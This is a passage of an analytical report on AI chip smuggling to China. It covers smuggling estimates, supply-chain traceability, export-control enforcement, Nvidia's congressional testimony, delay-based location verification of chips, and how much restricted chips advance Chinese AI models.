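| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Total through 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1,012,000 |
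| Epoch AI | Total through 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

ChinaTalk's total is 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's is 663,000. This gap is wider than the gap between their chip counts because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

In *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (2025), CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024. It based the estimate partly on Chinese online marketplaces, where CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and two sellers can advertise the same chips.

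Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China. The first starts from the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, and gives about 700,000.

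The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggled chips that investigators and journalists discover. For example, 200,000 correctly identified chips would imply a total of 250,000 if 80 percent are discovered, but two million if 10 percent are. Epoch AI's middle guess is 25 percent, which it based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are discovered, though neither is very similar to chip smuggling.

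Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the alleged total of 282,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 90 percent. If Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a Malaysian warehouse, the total would fall by about 40 percent.

The second estimate relies on what sellers tell reporters. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that smugglers had brought $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in about three months. A distributor, who would want customers to believe chips were available, told the paper, "There's no shortage", according to a copy of the story in aggregoctt's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*.

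The three groups' results are fairly close, but an error by CNAS could have affected all three, because ChinaTalk built its estimate on the one from CNAS and Epoch AI modeled its count of sellers on the same work. SemiAnalysis separately estimates that restricted Nvidia chips in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and roughly twice that with its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. That is above Epoch AI's middle figure but within its range, and the SemiAnalysis estimate may include chips smuggled in 2026.

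Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would make up about 20 percent of China's AI computing power at the low end of Epoch AI's range, 35 percent in the middle and 57 percent at the high end. Stopping all smuggling would have been an inconvenience to China's AI industry as a whole at the low end, but would have removed most of its computing power at the high end. The middle estimate of smuggled computing power is only about 3 percent of the world's total, or roughly what one American developer, xAI, had at the time.

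### Smuggling or renting

None of these smuggling estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may add a lot. For example, ByteDance's project in Malaysia involves about 36,000 B200s. Epoch AI's figures imply that a B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the project would come to about 90,000 H100-equivalents, or about a seventh of Epoch AI's middle estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

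How the government should respond depends on whether smuggling or lawful rental supplies more of the chips. Stopping smugglers takes more investigators, better inspections and help from the countries the chips pass through. The government would need a new rule to stop lawful rentals, and that rule would not affect a smuggled cluster inside China. Rentals can also be ended faster, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in a day, while a smuggled chip can keep running for years after the smuggler is imprisoned.

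In November 2026, CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips, and that some had leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A sale inside the United States isn't an export, so the seller generally doesn't need an export license, even if the buyer's ultimate parent company is Chinese. Preventing such sales would require checking who owns American buyers.

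The right response to Megaspeed similarly depends on facts that the government hasn't made public. If the 50,000 missing chips are in China, someone smuggled them, and the case is a matter for prosecutors. If they are in Malaysia and Chinese developers rented them, that was probably legal until November 2026. If Megaspeed is Chinese-controlled, the main failure was that suppliers sold it the chips without establishing who owned it.

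## Why it is hard to trace where chips end up

The suppliers that sold chips to Megaspeed may not have known who controlled it, and such ignorance is normal in the trade. An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it. Each company usually knows a lot about its customer but very little about anyone further along, and US law holds it responsible mainly for what it knows.

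### From the designer to the tenant

When Nvidia orders a batch of B300s from TSMC, TSMC knows that Nvidia is the customer but has little reason to care who buys the chips afterwards. Nvidia usually doesn't assemble the servers or sell them to the final buyer (Marketplace, 2025), so many of the chips go to server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo. Nvidia knows how many chips each of these companies bought and probably knows the biggest final customers, but it may never hear of a company in Kuala Lumpur that orders a few dozen servers.

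Server makers sell some machines directly and others through distributors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names three large distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and notes that distributors rarely deal with final customers. They supply resellers, mostly small firms spread around the world. By the time a reseller delivers a server, the records of where its chips have been are spread across several companies and countries. The reseller has dealt with the data center's owner, or with someone who claims to be the owner. An owner that rents the chips out knows who pays the bill but can't easily tell whom the tenant is working for.

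Jacob Feldgoise, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Marketplace that a server company can sell to a buyer it thinks is legitimate but is really in China, and the server ends up in Hong Kong or Shenzhen.

Nvidia's published accounts don't show where the chips end up either. The company used to report sales by billing address, which inflated Singapore's share. It now reports them by the country of the customer's headquarters, but it admits that the final customer and the chips may both be elsewhere, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*.

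### When a seller legally "knows"

A company breaks the rules if it sells a chip with "knowledge" that the buyer will divert it. The export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that diversion is highly probable, as well as certainty. Investigators can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

BIS publishes a list of warning signs, or "red flags". Avellar and Grunewald mention orders that don't fit the buyer's stated needs and equipment that doesn't suit the declared location. Other signs on the list are a customer who offers cash for a very expensive item, turns down routine installation, or gives a freight company as the final destination. A seller who notices a red flag must look into it before going ahead. Sellers also may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing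 how they will use the chips.

Suppose a new trading company in Malaysia with five employees orders 500 servers, each with eight B300s, and doesn't want help installing them. That is 4,000 chips, more than DePue's best estimate for any of the Chinese training runs he examined. The seller would have to ask where the data center is and who will use it. If the buyer produces a lease and photographs, the seller has to judge whether they are good enough. But if the same buyer splits the order among 20 resellers under different names, each reseller sees an ordinary order for 25 servers and may see no red flag.

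Companies along the chain are also hard to hold responsible. Nvidia and the server makers aren't liable for what a reseller does later unless they know it intends to divert the chips. A foreign reseller is liable, because US rules still apply to the chips abroad, and BIS can fine it on its own authority. But arresting the reseller's owner requires an indictment and usually an extradition, and examining its books requires help from its government.

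A seller may have little reason to ask a buyer more than the rules require, because the answer can lose it the sale or give it knowledge that would make the sale illegal. Carlo Caro's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* argues that Nvidia grew rich by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips landed. That is a fair description, but the incentive not to ask is stronger for some sellers than for others. As long as chips are scarce, Nvidia can refuse an order and sell the chips to somebody else, while a small reseller with one large customer can't replace that customer so easily. The incentive is probably strongest among the resellers, which American investigators have the most trouble reaching.

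### Who checks after the sale

BIS can send someone to look at the chips, a visit called an end-use check, but it can't do this for more than a small share of exports. "Right now, there's no reliable way" for BIS to know where chips end up after the first export, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

Avellar and Grunewald attribute the difficulty to the small budget and outdated technology of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They say the $450 million the Trump administration has requested from Congress for BIS in fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap. That sum is less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case, and it has to cover licensing and every other product BIS controls as well. BIS is also short of staff, according to Bloomberg reporting that CSET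 summarizes.

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a criminal violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. How much these penalties deter smugglers depends on their chances of getting caught. Epoch AI's middle guess is that investigators and journalists discover about a quarter of smuggled chips. Even if every discovery led to the maximum civil fine, a smuggler could expect to lose only half the value of each shipment on average, and a high enough markup would cover that. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people authorities can arrest. The FDD Action experts noted that insiders now have little reason to report violations, so rewards for informants might improve the odds of detection.

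Inspections can also fail. The replica servers in the Super Micro case had copied labels and serial numbers, and one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm in advance whom they will meet and to test whether the machines work. They rate on-site inspection as highly effective but too expensive to use routinely. Video inspection is cheaper, but the company being inspected could replace the camera feed with AI-generated video.

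They also discuss a cheaper method that doesn't require inspectors to travel. BIS would pick a few chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to the nearest US embassy or consulate. Suppose the owner has secretly sent a third of its chips to China. If BIS asks for ten at random, the chance that the owner still has all ten is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 percent. Sending in a few chips would not disrupt an honest data center much, because data centers already replace faulty ones. But BIS would need a registry of who owns which chip, and its staff would have to spot chips relabeled with another chip's serial number.

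American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This method can't trace chips in shipments that nobody already suspects.

### What Nvidia's executives told Congress

In May 2025, Jensen Huang said that there was no evidence of diversion and that Nvidia's buyers "monitor themselves very carefully". Members of two House committees questioned him about this behind closed doors for about 12 hours on December 1, 2026 (Associated Press, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026). Afterwards, a Republican committee chairman spoke of "willful blindness" and said that Huang had "recanted" his position on smuggling (Curi, *Willful blindness*, 2026).

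On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the supply chain was "complicated and vast" and had "sources of leakages". He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

The House committees had interviewed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, under oath the day before. Lawmakers found him more candid than Huang, and PBS News' *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Jensen Huang testimony in widening inquiry* (2026) reports that he was "forthright". But the two men's answers left it unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for export controls. ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026) reports that, according to lawmakers, Huang had told them "the buck stopped" with Teter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter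 told them it wasn't really him. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026) reports that Meeks concluded Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of compliance. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip company.

Teter's other answers suggest how one company's warning about a buyer can fail to reach other companies. He said that in October 2025 he ordered Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The joint statement from Commerce and Justice puts Megaspeed on Nvidia's "no sell" list four months earlier. Teter also said that since November Nvidia had blocked sales to other companies linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive,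 but that it might not have told the server makers that supply Southeast Asia about the ban. If it didn't, the ban may have had little effect, because Megaspeed itself had bought most of its chips through a server maker.

Teter told the committee that in 2025 he might not have suspected smuggling if up to 50 Blackwell chips could not be located. Replacing faulty chips could account for a gap of that size. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of an American supercomputing center that had to replace about 0.45 percent of its Nvidia chips each year. At that rate, a data center with 11,000 chips would replace about 50 a year. But a supplier can tell faulty chips from stolen ones only if someone keeps a record of the faulty ones.

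Much of this comes from lawmakers who were building a case against Nvidia, although members of both parties gave similar accounts. The House has since released the transcript of Teter's interview and, as CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports, Huang's. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that Teter also said he knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where its licensed H200s had ended up.

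In his written Senate testimony, Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them. Under the law, however, a company can "know" something that it deliberately avoided finding out. Nvidia's executives were at least aware that Megaspeed was under suspicion. In 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang and two other executives met Alice Huang and a lawyer for Megaspeed to discuss Singapore's investigation of her. Teter later asked BIS about its own investigation, and officials replied that sharing such information would be "highly unusual". Whether Nvidia did enough after that depends on what else it knew and when.

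### Measuring distance by delay

Remote checks on chips would not rely on sellers, paperwork or inspectors. The usual proposal uses trusted computers at known locations, called landmark servers. A landmark server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a unique secret key and sends back. The signature identifies the chip, and the response time limits how far it can be from the server.

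Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so if the answer takes *t* milliseconds,

maximum distance = 200 × *t* / 2 = 100 × *t* kilometers

Suppose a chip's owner says it is in a data center in the Malaysian state of Johor, 50 kilometers from a landmark server in Singapore. Over a perfectly straight fiber, a message from the server and the chip's reply would take half a millisecond in total. In practice the round trip takes longer, because the cable bends, the message is delayed at several points along the way, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. If the round trip takes 12 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,200 kilometers of Singapore. That is a very loose bound for a chip 50 kilometers away, but it rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore and where a chip would need at least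 26 milliseconds to reply over fiber.

If the network in Johor is congested and a chip's response takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometers from the server checking its location. That range includes Shenzhen, so the check can't show whether the chip is in Johor or has been moved there.

The method works less well near the Chinese border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so a server there would need a reply from a chip within 1.4 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China. Using several servers in different directions can narrow down the chip's location. According to Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, one start-up timed messages between an H100 and Google's data centers around the world and located the chip to within 500 kilometers. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Hanoi from the nearest Chinese cities.

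*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early version of the proposal from the think tank IAPS, explains that timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. A smuggler can delay a chip's answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make a signal travel faster than light. Radio signals travel about one and a half times as fast as signals in fiber, so a careful regulator would allow 150 kilometers per millisecond instead of 100. The 12-millisecond answer would then put the chip within 1,800 kilometers, which would still rule out Shenzhen.

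*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats converting delay into distance as one of the main technical problems. Subtracting the usual network delay from the measured time gives a much tighter estimate, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use unusually fast private lines to make a chip seem to be somewhere else. This would work against a system that subtracts ordinary internet delays, but not against one that relies only on the speed of light.

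The landmark servers and their software would cost little compared with the chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Spread over a million chips, even the higher running cost is $12.50 per chip per year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a lower figure from the same earlier study, under $1 million over several years for setup and maintenance, with several dozen servers. These figures leave out the cost of the investigators needed to follow up on suspicious results.

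### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has part of a system for locating chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. The location feature works by timing messages to servers that Nvidia runs, and was due to appear first on Blackwell chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

Fleet Intelligence was originally optional. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the software for "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. It described the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The company also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and said it was creating the post of chief compliance officer. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000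 chips at the time, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. That version would require "chip security mechanisms" before export for chips in the export categories that cover advanced AI chips and the computers containing them, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

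The bill would not require any particular technology. The House version calls for location checks that use whatever techniques are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Companies could use timed messages, inspections or their own attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the bill, says on-site audits would suit data centers that aren't connected to the internet. This flexibility makes the bill easier for companies to accept, but its effect would depend on how Commerce applies it. Attestations rely on companies' honesty, and the smugglers in the known cases had plenty of convincing paperwork.

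The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could of course do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his claim. Foster has an interest in the bill, but Fleet Intelligence supports his account. Nvidia could hardly require its cloud customers abroad to use that software if finding a chip's rough location were infeasible.

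### False alarms and stolen keys

A chip that stops responding may have gone to China, but it may also be broken, in storage or behind a failed network connection. If 0.45 percent of a million exported chips were replaced each year, 4,500 would stop responding annually for that reason alone, and BIS could not visit them all. Investigators could instead look for thousands of chips that stop responding at once, as would happen if a smuggler emptied a data center, since faults affect only a few chips at a time.

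Resale makes chips harder to trace because an honest buyer may move a chip without telling anyone. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Feldgoise and two colleagues, therefore recommends making one organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. It also recommends that a certified third party run the tracking servers, because a chip designer would have a conflict of interest.

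Smugglers could also attack the system. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel point out that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its secret key. An ordinary computer in Johor could then use a copy of the key to answer for a chip that is really in Shenzhen, and the timing would look right. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical quirks rather than by secret keys, and in small tests this picked out the right chip up to 100 percent of the time. Nobody knows yet whether it would work as well for millions of chips. Attackers could also fake the timing by taking over a landmark server.

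A smuggler can also keep the chip offline. A chip can't respond while it is in a crate, so the method can't track a diversion in transit. The system would show that the chip had gone missing, and perhaps when, but not where it went. That would still be useful against smugglers who show inspectors a working data center and then take it apart, because the chips would stop responding soon after the inspectors left.

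Avellar and Grunewald rate timed messages, on-site inspection and requests to return random chips as highly effective. CSET prefers timed messages, backed by physical inspections, but warns that the method's "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. CSET's caution seems justified, because such a system would mainly produce leads, which are useful only to the extent that BIS can follow them up.

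### Fears of hidden access

*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over what the regulator called "serious security issues" in the H20 chip. The regulator cited American experts as saying that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no "kill switches" or backdoors (hidden means of access) and argued that both would be bad ideas. Nvidia sees tracking as part of the same problem because it believes tracking makes foreign customers trust American chips less.

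Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* argues that checking a chip's location by timing its reply requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, and that the bill doesn't require them either. The chip only has to sign a number and return it. The Center for AI Safety adds that companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Opponents have compared the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device designed to let the US government read the messages it protected, but the location check would not give anyone access to what a chip is computing.

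These replies answer the technical objection better than the commercial one. A foreign customer still has to trust that the software does only what Nvidia says and that Washington won't ask for more later. Beijing has reason to encourage these doubts because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf have few other suppliers, so they would probably accept the checks while Nvidia's lead lasts.

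### A chip in the right place with the wrong user

A location check can't identify who is using a chip. A check from a landmark server in Singapore would have shown that the B200s that ByteDance used in Malaysia were where their owner said they were. Until November 2026 this mostly limited what the policy could achieve, because renting the chips was generally legal. Under the new rule on remote access, the legality of a rental depends on who the tenant is, which a location check can't establish.

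Supporters of location checks can reply that they designed the checks to catch smugglers, and that cloud companies can check their own customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies could compare a tenant's stated purpose with public records of its business, and that auditors could examine how much computing power each customer receives. They rate the first method's effectiveness as low and the second's as medium, both well below their rating for location checks. An audit would be unlikely to miss a tenant that rents 3,000 Blackwell chips for three months, but it can't easily establish who is behind the tenant. Foster plans to go further by introducing a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced chips.

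## What restricted chips add to Chinese models

Catching smugglers and checking tenants is worthwhile only if Chinese models would be noticeably weaker without restricted chips. Supporters of tighter controls assume they would be, and many opponents assume the opposite. A rough calculation from published estimates suggests that smuggled chips save China's AI industry one to seven months. The benefit may be larger for the companies that rely on them most.

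### DeepSeek's cheap model

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 is based on an earlier model, V3, and DeepSeek's paper on V3 implied that training V3 had cost just $5.6 million (2.788 million chip-hours at about $2 each). American technology stocks fell, and many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed, since a Chinese company had come close to the best American models with a few weakened chips.

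In *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to Congress, Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but he rejected the further claim that leading developers don't need huge numbers of chips. The $5.6 million covered only the final, successful training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it, the fine-tuning after it or the cost of serving users. Allen cited SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepSeek and its parent, a trading firm, had about 50,000 Hopper chips and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. SemiAnalysis relied on unnamed sources, but even a tenth of that sum would be about 29 times the cost of the run.

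DeepSeek's H800s were also legal when Chinese companies bought them. According to Allen, US officials had expected the 2022 rule to leave China with the V100, a chip from 2017, because they thought Nvidia would need years to design a better one that complied. Instead, Nvidia blew fuses in finished chips to slow their links. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't change the rule until October 2023. Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products to China over roughly that period. V3 therefore shows what a very good team could do with chips that the controls had allowed, but not what it could have done without them.

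The most general reply to the DeepSeek argument is that efficiency and computing power multiply each other:

effective computing power = number of chips × useful work per chip

Suppose one developer has 2,000 chips and another has 20,000. If the smaller one finds a method that doubles the useful work per chip and the larger one copies it, they have the equivalent of 4,000 and 40,000 chips, and the gap is still tenfold, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out. American developers did copy DeepSeek. Jerry Tworek, who led research at OpenAI, credited one of DeepSeek's training methods with speeding up the work of most American labs, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025).

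Scarcity probably encouraged DeepSeek to look for such methods, as Hugging Face and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggest. Several of its techniques suit chips with slow links between them, which is also good evidence that it did use H800s. But finding new methods takes chips too. Epoch AI notes that AI developers use most of their computing power for experiments, and that the companies with the most chips have produced many of the most important ideas.

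The multiplication argument is only about who is ahead. If Washington is worried that China will build a model that can hack into power stations, the risk depends on how many chips it takes to build such a model. Efficiency gains lower that number for every developer, including those far behind.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI estimates each model's ability from which questions it gets right and how hard they are, on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4-Pro solves half the time.

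DeepSeek's own results showed V4-Pro matching American models that were only two months old. CAISI's estimate differs because it used different tests. V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent on a private test of converting software from one programming language to another. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because it chose its tests before seeing the results and developers can't train for questions they haven't seen. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and reports that independent measures show a steady gap, while CAISI found a widening one.

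Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the gap between Chinese and American models look much smaller in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of building web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) found that two popular indexes give very different results on that question. Artificial Analysis's index gives 58 percent of its weight to short coding problems and tasks that models carry out as agents, while Epoch AI's combines many tests and adjusts for their difficulty.

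| Who measured | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | The best at each time | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| scaling01, July 2026, on Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | About 5 |
| scaling01, July 2026, on Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3 | About 1.5 |

In mid-2026, Chinese models trailed American ones by roughly five to eight months in broad ability, and by much less in some kinds of coding. These figures compare released models, and scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back stronger ones. The figures also measure how long ago American developers had a model as good as China's best. China may need longer than that to reach today's American level. In July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would take 9 to 11 months from April to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

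Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) cites a Stanford report's finding that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model leading by 2.7 percent in March. A percentage gap can't be compared directly with a gap measured in months, because a few points may take a day or a year to make up, depending on the test.

### From computing power to months

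The gap in computing power is much wider. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, while Epoch AI's figures for all of China come to about 1.9 million. Google had about 5 million, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That would put China's share at a little under a tenth. Epoch AI also found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together.

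There is a simple way to turn a shortage of computing power into a delay. If effective computing power quadruples every year, a developer with a quarter as much as its rival is one year behind. In general,

delay in months = 12 × ln(*f*) / ln(*g*)

where *f* is how many times less computing power the developer has and *g* is how many times effective computing power grows in a year. OpenAI's hardware quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and better methods made each chip more useful as well. China's hardware has probably grown more slowly. It therefore makes sense to try a *g* of 4 and a *g* of 10.

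A tenfold shortage then gives a delay of 20 months if *g* is 4 and 12 months if *g* is 10. Chinese models are only five to eight months behind, so their developers must be making up part of the shortage in other ways, such as learning from American models.

The same formula gives a rough value for smuggled chips when applied to Epoch AI's low, middle and high estimates of their share of China's computing power at the end of 2025. For example, removing 35 percent of that computing power would leave 65 percent, which makes *f* about 1.5.

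| Smuggled share of China's computing power | Delay without it, if *g* is 4 | Delay without it, if *g* is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 2 months | 1 month |
| 35 percent | 4 months | 2 months |
| 57 percent | 7 months | 4 months |

These figures assume that every developer has the same share of smuggled chips. A leading developer with more than its share would lose more time, and one that rents chips abroad could lose access to those too. The table also treats the loss as happening once. If China kept losing a supply it had counted on, its computing power would grow more slowly and the delay would lengthen every year. But developers would replace some of the lost chips, which would shorten the delay.

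### What Chinese developers expect

Scientists at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu AI have said in general terms that a shortage of computing power is holding China back. In November 2026, Reuters reported more specific forecasts from unnamed people familiar with two companies. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to the Reuters story as carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast followed the US rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19.

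Moonshot released Kimi K2, K2.5 and K3 six months apart, which fits the six-month figure. If computing power alone set this pace, losing the computing power it uses abroad would double the interval only if that were about half of its total. The share would have to be larger if some of the work doesn't depend on chips. For example, if two of the six months go to such work, the other four would have to stretch to ten, which implies losing 60 percent of its computing power.

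If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would fall another six months behind with each one. That effect is much larger than the table suggests for China as a whole, and it would make overseas chips very important to Moonshot. But Moonshot may have exaggerated in the hope that Washington would relax the rule. The forecast also depends on a complete cutoff, and Moonshot might find other chips or train smaller models.

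Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (weights), in November, but it is already late. One of The Business Times' sources said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027, but attributed part of the existing delay to American companies' defenses against distillation. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has only 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let the model match others three or four times as large. If that is true, it is another case of a company under pressure finding a more efficient method, which larger rivals can then try to copy.

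### Chinese chips as a replacement

Huawei can probably replace only part of what Chinese developers would lose. David Feith's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output comes to roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, assuming a B300 counts for about 2.5 H100s, as a B200 does. That is less than Epoch AI's middle estimate of about 660,000 for all chips smuggled through 2025. However, Feith's range may be too low. Some experts think Huawei shipped 800,000 chips in 2025. If they are right and each chip was worth half an H100, Huawei added 400,000 H100-equivalents that year, although some of those chips contained parts made by TSMC.

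The limits on Huawei's output have changed. Allen reported in 2025 that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, had enough lithography machines but was short of American tools for etching and inspecting chips. Two other Chinese chipmakers sold SMIC unused tools of this kind that they had bought legally. SMIC then expected to process 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, enough for millions of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips a year if it made nothing else. But Huawei also needs that capacity for phones and laptops. Every AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, and China can probably make more processors than it can supply with such memory, so Huawei's output over the next year or two may depend more on the Chinese memory maker CXMT than on SMIC.

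Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese chips were closing the gap in calculating speed and data transfer but still faced major bottlenecks. Software is one of them. Allen said that a shortage of compatible programs left many Huawei chips underused, and that moving all of DeepSeek's work from Nvidia's software to Huawei's would probably take years.

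Chinese chips are more useful for serving models than for training them. Serving means running a finished model to answer users' questions, and a company can divide that work among many small groups of chips that exchange little data with each other. In training, slow links or a few faulty chips can hold up all the others. In early 2025, the cloud company SiliconFlow was running DeepSeek's R1 on Huawei chips within weeks of the model's release. By that autumn, DeepSeek had a new model ready to run on Huawei and Cambricon chips on the day of its release, according to Hugging Face.

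Serving models on Chinese chips still helps with training, because it frees Nvidia chips. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A Chinese developer with the same split could double the number of Nvidia chips it used for research by moving all its serving to Huawei chips. The switch would also make a small number of smuggled Blackwells more valuable, because the developer could keep them for the jobs that Chinese chips do worst.

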